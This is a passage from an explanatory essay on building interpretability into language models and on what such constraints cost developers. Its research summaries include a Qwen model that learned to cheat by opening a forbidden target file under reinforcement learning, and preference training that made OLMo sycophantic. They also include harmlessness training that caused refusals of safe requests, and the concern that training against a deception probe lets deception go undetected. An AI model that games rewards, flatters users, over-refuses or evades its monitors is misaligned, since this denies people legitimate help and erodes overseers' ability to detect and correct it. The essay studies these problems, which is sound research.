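If the dense model gives a closing double quotation mark a probability of 90% and a single one 10%, and the hybrid gives them 60% and 40%, the penalty is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. The hybrid terms are needed because a translation with a small error can still lose the one detail that later layers depend on. They cover only runs that switch models once, whereas the eight blocks of a four-layer transformer allow 2⁸ = 256 mixtures of sparse and dense.

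Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by steering a four-layer dense model through the sparse models paired with it. The first test used code with a string that opened with a double quotation mark. One channel in the sparse model distinguishes double marks from single ones. Suppose its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the decoder maps the channel to the dense direction (0.5, 0, −0.3). Changing the channel from 1 to −1 then changes the dense activations by −2 × (0.5, 0, −0.3) = (−1, 0, 0.6). When the researchers made this kind of edit in the actual models, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

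The second test paired the dense model with a different sparse model. After "return True" the model should start a new line, and after "while True" it should write a colon. The researchers edited a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except". This made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker than in the first test.

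Both results are consistent with the channel representing the same property in the two models. They are weaker evidence that the dense model closes strings by the same steps, since an edit can control an output through a route that the unedited model doesn't use. The researchers also picked the channels by hand, and they call the work preliminary. A sparse partner for a whole frontier model would be far too expensive, so they suggest training one only on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal.

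### Thinning the attention of a finished model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the existing model itself. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a sliver of weight, so some information flows between all pairs of positions. Their version adds a gate to each pair, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

gate between i and j = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

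Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the lists of numbers that the attention head already uses to match position i with position j. A dot product of 3 opens the gate 95% of the time, and a dot product of −4 opens it 2% of the time. The gate multiplies the usual attention weight, so the original model's weights still work at the start.

Training then minimises

expected number of open gates + λ × (prediction loss − target loss)

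and adjusts λ as it goes. While the model predicts better than the target, λ falls and training closes more gates. When the loss rises above the target, λ rises until the model recovers. Nobody has to guess how much sparsity the model can bear.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections left | 0.22% | 0.44% |

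The final losses came within 0.01 of the targets. Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original loss, which is nearly right. OLMo's loss rose by 0.04, so it gives the correct token about 4% less probability on geometric average.

To measure circuits, they ranked components by their effect and counted how many they needed to explain 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, the number of heads needed fell from 61 to 9. The head counts are more informative than the connection counts, because a method that turns off more than 99% of the connections necessarily leaves fewer to count.

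Sparse attention also helps with a weakness of attribution graphs, which usually don't explain why a head moved information from one word to another. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary GPT-2. Computing one graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed gates have no influence to measure. Draye and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat this analysis on OLMo, and they left the MLPs dense, so the neurons are no easier to interpret.

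### Shrinking one circuit at a time

A circuit found after such retraining describes the retrained model, but may not describe the original. This matters only if the developer keeps using the original. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested whether the circuit also describes the original model, for a method that shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour.

Each round closes the 30% of connections that seem to matter least, then trains a small adapter to reproduce the original model's output probabilities using the remaining connections. It is trained on these probabilities because training on correct answers alone would let it relearn the task through any surviving path. A controller keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points and prediction error on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it restores the previous state and tries a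 smaller cut.

Across four behaviours and eight models of up to about 4 billion parameters, the circuits were smaller than those from the best search of an unmodified model in 30 of 32 cases, and 8.1 times smaller on average. Running the same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so retraining accounts for most of the gain. In one of the two failures, the condensed circuit kept 1,877 connections, compared with 798 for the ordinary search.

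A computer can test every subset of the connections in a small circuit, but not in a large one. A circuit of 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, while a circuit of 400 has 2⁴⁰⁰. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of connections in each of 19 circuits, and in 11 of them no smaller subset worked.

The best comparison with the original model comes from a task whose circuit in GPT-2 earlier researchers had already described. The model should answer "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which had documented roles. An equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model had 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role. Condensation had therefore kept part of the known mechanism. The condensed circuits also predicted the original models' mistakes better than unmodified circuits of the same size in 10 of 11 cases, but this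 is weak evidence because an ordinary circuit cut to that size has usually lost much of the behaviour.

### Training settings that help or hinder analysis

Developers also affect later analysis unintentionally, through routine settings such as weight decay that they choose for performance. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* varied weight decay and other settings across 64 small vision transformers trained to recognise traffic signs. Of these settings, weight decay had the most influence on how well sparse autoencoders worked. In matched runs, the autoencoders changed abruptly at a weight decay of about 0.01, from using the same few features repeatedly below that value to using a diverse set above it.

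The exact threshold probably won't carry over to other models, because in common optimisers the learning rate also affects how much weights shrink at each step. But *ViSAEBench* supports the general point. Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 autoencoders on five larger vision transformers and found that most of the variation in quality came from the transformer. A disappointing dictionary may therefore reflect how the model was trained, and a better autoencoder may not fix it.

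*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) extends the point to models in which researchers plant an unusual behaviour to test auditing methods. How easy such a model is to interpret depends strongly on how the researchers trained it, so an auditing method may pass or fail partly by luck.

A training setting can also improve one kind of interpretability and leave another unchanged. Topographic training arranges a network's units on a map and encourages neighbouring units to behave alike. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) found that this concentrated circuits in fewer places but did not make neurons or sparse-autoencoder features more selective. The features' average selectivity stayed between 0.021 and 0.026 at every strength of topographic training. The strongest setting lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 59.6%.

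### From discovery to design and back

Researchers can alternate between analyzing models and designing them. An analysis of modular addition led to Yildirim's sphere, and a further analysis checked whether the expected circles had formed. Sparse models are also going through a second round of design and analysis. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined, weight by weight, story models that join a sparse core to a dense output layer. They report that this design loses less capability than full sparsity.

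For language, designers would first need to know which shapes to build in, and the usual tools may obscure them. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every sparse autoencoder imposes its own assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, which limits what it can detect, so discovery always involves some imposed structure. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, gives an example in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. Its researchers found a region of a language model's activations that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split this region among 23 features with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Token 'Nor' starting words", and none of the labels refers to rhyme.

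The company tests such shapes by steering along them, as in the experiments on days of the week. In a simple network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley, steering along the curve that represents the car's position made the predicted car roll smoothly up and down the hill.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire ran a fuller version of the cycle on chest X-rays in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. To make this shortcut as tempting as possible, the researchers used 1,152 training images in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. They then took four steps:

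1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on an existing X-ray model and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups of patients.
2. A language model looked at each feature and scored how likely it was to be a false cue. It picked out tubes, electrode leads and text at the edge of the image.
3. The researchers turned these features into a few directions in the activations.
4. They trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions.

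For a single direction v, one version of the penalty is the average of

((gradient of the output · v) × (z · v))²

where z is the activation. The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to a change along v, and the second measures how much of v is present. The penalty is zero if the output ignores the cue, even when the model still represents it.

Accuracy on the worst-served group of patients was 33.3% without the penalty and 56.0% with balanced training images. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% without anyone labelling the drains. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little.

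After applying the penalty to a similar problem with birds and backgrounds, the researchers examined the network again. Images generated to activate its "waterbird" output showed mostly scenery before the penalty and birds after it.

### Goodfire's case for intentional design

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes making this kind of intervention a normal part of training. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data or rewards and train again, without seeing what the model learns from each example. In the essay's illustration, a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in the voice of a pirate gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate.

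To separate the two lessons, Goodfire multiplies each dictionary feature's strength by the dot product of its direction with the gradient, and averages the result over the text. If a "pirate speech" feature has a strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 at some token, it contributes 0.6 there. The resulting list estimates how the update would affect each feature, and a person, or a language model following written principles, could choose which lessons to keep. Goodfire stresses that it doesn't want to write human rules into networks by hand. It also wants to avoid working against the training signal, because a model under pressure to learn something from its data tends to learn it another way. Goodfire cites gradient routing as one of its inspirations.

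A test on sycophancy provides the strongest evidence so far that using internal signals can achieve what changing the training data cannot. Preference training had made the language model OLMo 3 more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, although fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic. Fel and colleagues found that removing suspicious examples helped only slightly. Penalising reliance on a sycophancy direction kept the behaviour near its level before preference training and preserved most of the gains from that training. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

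They then tested whether internal signals could reduce cheating. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to solve number puzzles without opening a file that contained the target. Within ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, it went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in all of them. When the researchers subtracted an internal "cheating" score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of puzzles honestly. It also cheated far less on chess puzzles, which it had not trained on.

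The results for harmlessness were less clear-cut. A reward based on an internal harmfulness score, computed by a frozen copy of the model, cut harmful answers to nearly zero in two models, but they also refused 14–20% of safe requests. Some longer runs ended with the model producing moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well.

### Training against the detector

Goodfire's essay drew an objection that applies to much of this work. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum post, calls the plan an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", on the grounds that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception. The penalty falls if the model stops deceiving, but it also falls if the probe stops detecting deception, which can happen without any intent on the model's part.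 In the second case, the developers would see a better score while the model still deceived, and they could no longer rely on the probe to discover this.

Experiments partly support the worry. Both Fel and colleagues and *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that probes used in training can become less reliable, although newly fitted probes usually still detected the concept. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this holds for frontier models.

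The objection is weaker against fixed constraints. In the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, a weight of zero transmits nothing, whatever the rest of the model does, and training uses no detector that the model could learn to satisfy. The gates of Draye and colleagues are similar because the penalty directly counts open connections. Steerling-8B less clearly avoids the objection, because its concept loss rewards agreement with human labels and leaves room for leakage.

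A fixed constraint guarantees only the form it fixes. SoLU models satisfied their constraint but apparently passed features along in small activations that analysts overlooked. Developers can also optimize a measure indirectly, without training on it, for instance by trying twenty designs and keeping the one that looks most interpretable. Fel and colleagues argue that developers already do this when they adjust rewards after catching a model cheating.

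Goodfire's main reply is to use one set of tools for training and keep another for checking. It would use sparse autoencoders and transcoders during training, when tools must need little compute. It would reserve slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals and models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, for a thorough examination before release. Goodfire calls such solutions hypothetical and concedes that interpretability tools may share assumptions, which would limit how independent the second set can be. For example, if both sets assume that concepts are directions, both could miss a concept that the model represents in another way. The company also says that its hallucination probe, which it ran on a frozen copy of the model to supply rewards, could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This result is encouraging, but Goodfire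 has a commercial interest in it.

Other replies defend researching these methods more than using them. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection for straightforward training of language models, but argues that other forms deserve study. Its example is the human brain, which seems to reward or punish us for believing that a friend is happy or suffering, even when the friend is far away. Such a reward has to depend on something inside the brain's learned model of the world. *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* leaves open whether such methods would do more good than harm in frontier models, but argues that not finding out would be a mistake. Its author thinks they would be so awkward to add to current frontier training that neither the risk nor the benefit is imminent.

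## What imposed structure costs a competing developer

A developer is unlikely to adopt a more readable design that leaves its models far behind those of its rivals. Two well-known arguments lead to opposite conclusions about how large that gap would be. According to one, a readable model is often no less accurate. According to the other, designs that simply use more computation eventually outperform those with built-in human knowledge.

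### Many good models, some of them readable

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. When data are limited, there is rarely a single best model. Suppose a lender's records include income and rent, which nearly always rise together. Models that use income alone, rent alone or a complicated mixture of the two will predict defaults about equally well. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and the collection of all near-optimal models the Rashomon set. Rudin reasons that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand.

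Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions considerably.

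Rudin makes the claim most strongly for structured data, in which each input already has a meaning, such as an age or a number of arrests. A language model's tokens and activations don't come with such clear meanings. Simple models also make the search easier. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for certain decision trees and scoring systems, and then choose from it. Nobody can do this for language models, because each candidate requires a training run.

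Language models probably have large Rashomon sets. *VAR* (2025) attributes large sets to noise and finite data, and text is noisy in that many different words could follow most sentences. Madsen and colleagues therefore object that even a perfect post-hoc explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set, and another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside. A fixed list of concepts gives every run the same named variables, but leakage could still make the contents of those variables differ between runs.

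Rudin does not estimate the resources needed to reach the readable model. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) measured them for one design in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Their ParityTransformer has a sparse bottleneck before every MLP, so the MLP receives only a few active directions from a very large dictionary. Loading a learned dictionary at every layer would be slow, so the chip computes each direction from the feature's index number, as a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, this construction guarantees that no two directions, scaled to length 1, have a dot product above about 0.04.

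A ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.81, compared with 2.83 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. So an equally accurate, sparser model existed, as Rudin would expect. But it needed 20 billion training tokens, compared with 3 billion for the ordinary model, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 6.7 × 1.22 = 8.2 times as long. The gain in readability was uneven. Mack and colleagues could change the model's answers on three known circuits with fewer edits than they needed with sparse autoencoders on an ordinary model, but automatic descriptions predicted its features less well.

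### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes the opposite forecast, based on the history of AI. Researchers spent years encoding human understanding of chess, and then a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then plateaus, and general methods that can use more computation as it becomes available eventually do better.

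Neural module networks fit this pattern closely, since they relied on a human-made list of operations and general-purpose models displaced them. A concept bottleneck looks vulnerable for the same reason, although Guide Labs can reply that computation, rather than people, produced most of its list of concepts. Sutton's history applies much less to sparse weights, which build in no knowledge of language. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks kept convolution, which builds in the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

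The researchers in these stories added knowledge to make their systems perform better. A developer who imposes structure to inspect a model might accept slightly worse performance. The plateau Sutton forecasts is a bigger problem, because it implies that the performance gap widens as computation grows.

### From extra compute to delay

A single unit makes these costs easier to compare. Suppose a constraint multiplies the compute needed for a given level of capability by k, and the compute of frontier training runs grows g-fold each year. The constrained developer catches up with today's unconstrained models when compute has grown by a factor of k. If that takes d years, then gᵈ = k, so

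delay in years = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Spending figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, so these budgets buy roughly 6 and 4.5 times as much compute each year, although not all of it goes to training.

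Growth may slow for two reasons. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of past growth, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach their longest sensible duration, about nine months, by around 2027. Epoch AI also points out that the top laboratories have been taking a rising share of the world's AI compute, which can't continue indefinitely. Once their share stops rising, their growth would depend more on total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the last column shows what would happen if g fell to that rate.

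| k | Delay at g = 5 | Range for g from 6 to 4 | Delay at g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 weeks | 19 to 25 days | 5 weeks |
| 8 | 1.3 years | 1.2 to 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 14 | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 2.6 to 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.9 to 5.0 years | 7.5 years |

The last two rows cover the estimated handicap of weight-sparse models. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the handicap, a thousandfold handicap means a delay of a little over four years, which is still a very long time in this market. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. At g = 5, a constraint with k between about 2.2 and 2.6 would cause the same delay.

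A developer could try to avoid the delay by paying k times as much, which is feasible when k is small. But if an ordinary training run cost $100 million, a constrained equivalent at k = 100 would cost $10 billion, roughly what Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### A factor that changes with scale

The delay stays constant only if k does. Suppose k is 1.1 today but doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At g = 5, frontier compute grows about ten-million-fold in a decade. By then k would be about 140, and the delay would have grown from three weeks to three years. This growth might be hard to predict from small experiments.

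The ParityTransformer's penalty seems to shrink as the model grows. A version with 205 million parameters needed 9.4 times as many tokens as an ordinary transformer and took 1.47 times as long per token, which gives a k of about 14, compared with 8 for the larger model. Mack and colleagues give a range of 8 to 14 for the larger model, but 14 fits the smaller one better. The true drop in k may be greater, because the small model finished slightly behind its ordinary counterpart and the large one slightly ahead. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger ordinary model trained on only about two tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers normally use, so the comparison may not hold for a fully trained model.

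For concept bottlenecks, the extra parameters alone would make k about 1.04 at Steerling-8B's size, a delay of nine days. That is a lower bound because it assumes the model learns as much from each token as it would without the constraint. Guide Labs' scaling fits and benchmark comparisons don't establish how much learning is lost. After instruction tuning, however, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while LLaDA, another diffusion model of its size, averaged 54.7%. Even a reliable trend would have to be extrapolated far beyond Steerling-8B to cover frontier models. xAI's Grok 4, for example, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in training, roughly 6,600 times as many as Steerling-8B.

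### Costs outside the formula

Labeling text takes little compute if a language model can do it. Guide Labs used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to label 1.24 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. Developers could reuse the labels for any later model trained on the same text. People would still have to decide which concepts matter and whether the labels are accurate enough.

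Slower inference may be more serious, because it raises the cost of every reply. OpenAI describes dense models as fundamentally more efficient to deploy than sparse ones. If a sparse model cost 100 times as much to run as a dense one, and chip performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the sparse model would take about 11.5 years to become as cheap as the dense model is today. By then the dense model would also be 100 times cheaper, so the sparse model would still cost 100 times as much.

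Constraints can also prevent a developer from adopting new ideas. In their survey of interpretable language models, Gao and colleagues list reduced expressiveness or flexibility as a possible drawback of all five families of design. If a constrained architecture missed improvements equivalent to 10% more compute each year, k would rise from 1 to 2.6 in a decade, a delay of seven months. But algorithmic improvements that work equally well in both designs would shorten the delay, because they make effective compute grow faster than g.

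An unusual architecture is also riskier to train. Steerling-8B's designers used small tests to choose a schedule for hiding tokens, but it proved too aggressive in the full run. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before the researchers changed the schedule. The problem came from the diffusion design rather than the concepts, but any developer who departs from standard methods faces similar surprises.

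### The bill for post-hoc analysis

Discovery leaves k for the main training run at 1, but it takes compute of its own. The fastest dictionaries train in minutes, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports 13 minutes on one H100 chip for a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens. Larger ones take much longer. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 and 352 chip-hours on older A100 chips for single layers of two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The compute needed also rises with the size of the model under study. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), 30 dictionaries averaged about 1.1 chip-hours each for a 2-billion-parameter model and 4 for a 9-billion-parameter one.

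Testing a dictionary can take more compute than training it. The experiments in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used about 84 chip-hours to train 16 dictionaries on language models and 500 to 650 chip-hours to evaluate them, largely because the experimenters tested each dictionary at many points during training.

Covering a whole family of models is a much larger project. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, 37 times as many as in the largest model covered. McDougall and colleagues had to split the multi-layer dictionaries across many chips and use specialised software to keep the computation manageable. Most of this work has to be repeated for a new model. Google DeepMind trained new dictionaries when Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2, and fine-tuned a separate version of each dictionary for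 the chat models.

Each new dictionary needs new labels. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. If a language model read 5,000 tokens to label and test each feature, it would read 170 billion tokens in total, which would cost $170,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Large developers can easily afford this, though many outside researchers can't.

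Time may matter more than money. A developer who delays a model's release by three weeks for an audit loses as much time as one who adopts a constraint with k = 1.1. An imposed structure would save time overall if it shortened the audit by more than the delay it caused.

None of these figures includes the cost of missing a mechanism. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on average, dictionaries shared only 56% of their features. Rudin argues that explanations that agree with a model 90% of the time are wrong the other 10%, so a user who can't tell which ones are wrong has reason to distrust them all. A developer looking for deception could lose more from one missed mechanism than it spends on all the computing.

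### Work that AI now does

Rudin wrote in 2018 that interpretable models demand a lot of analysts' time and expertise. Language models now do much of that work. Guide Labs used one to judge 21.3 million pairings of tags and passages, and people checked a sample of 50 passages. AI has also contributed to design. Mack and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.6 with suggesting the construction from the theory of error-correcting codes that keeps their dictionary directions nearly perpendicular.

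Discovery already relies on language models to label features. If AI makes labour cheaper, that will probably help discovery more than imposed structure, because much of the expense of discovery is interpreting what a tool has found. The main expense of imposed structure is compute, which AI can reduce only by finding better algorithms or software. But more labour doesn't solve every problem of discovery, since an agent that labels the features in a faulty dictionary will miss any that the dictionary lacks.

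### Who pays and who benefits

Only the developer can impose structure on a frontier model, so the developer bears the delay and the running costs. Outside auditors have to work with the model as the developer trained it. If they have its weights, they can fit probes and dictionaries, or retrain a copy to make it sparser, but the retrained copy isn't the model people use. If they have only its outputs, they can do neither.

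The benefits of imposed structure are spread more widely than the costs. A developer gains from finding bugs sooner, and perhaps from customers in medicine or finance who need explanations. But if the structure prevents a serious accident, most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Rudin describes a similar problem in criminal justice, where a defendant can suffer for years because of an error in a risk score while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

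Rudin's other explanation for the popularity of black boxes, that companies profit from keeping their models obscure, applies less well to language models. A company can't easily charge for a three-rule list that anyone can copy. But an interpretable language model would still have billions of weights, which its developer could keep secret while selling access as usual. Cost is a bigger obstacle for these models than the loss of trade secrets.

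*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* argues that developers could accept some loss of capability from imposed structure, since they already accept some from safety training. But safety training also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, which gives developers a commercial reason to accept the loss. A large k would be harder to accept without coordination. If every developer adopted a constraint with k = 100, they would keep their relative positions, but any one of them could gain a lead of almost three years by dropping it.

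### Laboratories and rules

OpenAI has gone furthest among the large laboratories in publicly exploring interpretable architectures. In November 2025 it called its sparse models a promising complement to post-hoc analysis and "a very ambitious bet", but warned that the approach might not extend to more capable systems. It suggested more efficient methods might be easier to deploy. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview both relied on analysis after training. No company committed in this work to using an interpretable architecture for its main models.

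A rule could change the incentives, but not if companies can comply just by providing explanations. Rudin observes that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, concerns a right to an explanation of automated decisions and doesn't require an interpretable model. It is also unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. A company can therefore keep an opaque model and add a low-effort explanation afterwards.

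Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. For language models, its effect would depend on whether regulators considered cost. The ParityTransformer matched the loss of an ordinary model of its size, so a literal reading of the rule might ban the ordinary model, even though the ParityTransformer cost eight times as much to train. The weaker rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Language-model developers could comply by training small models with and without a constraint, at several sizes and on the same data, and publishing k for each size.
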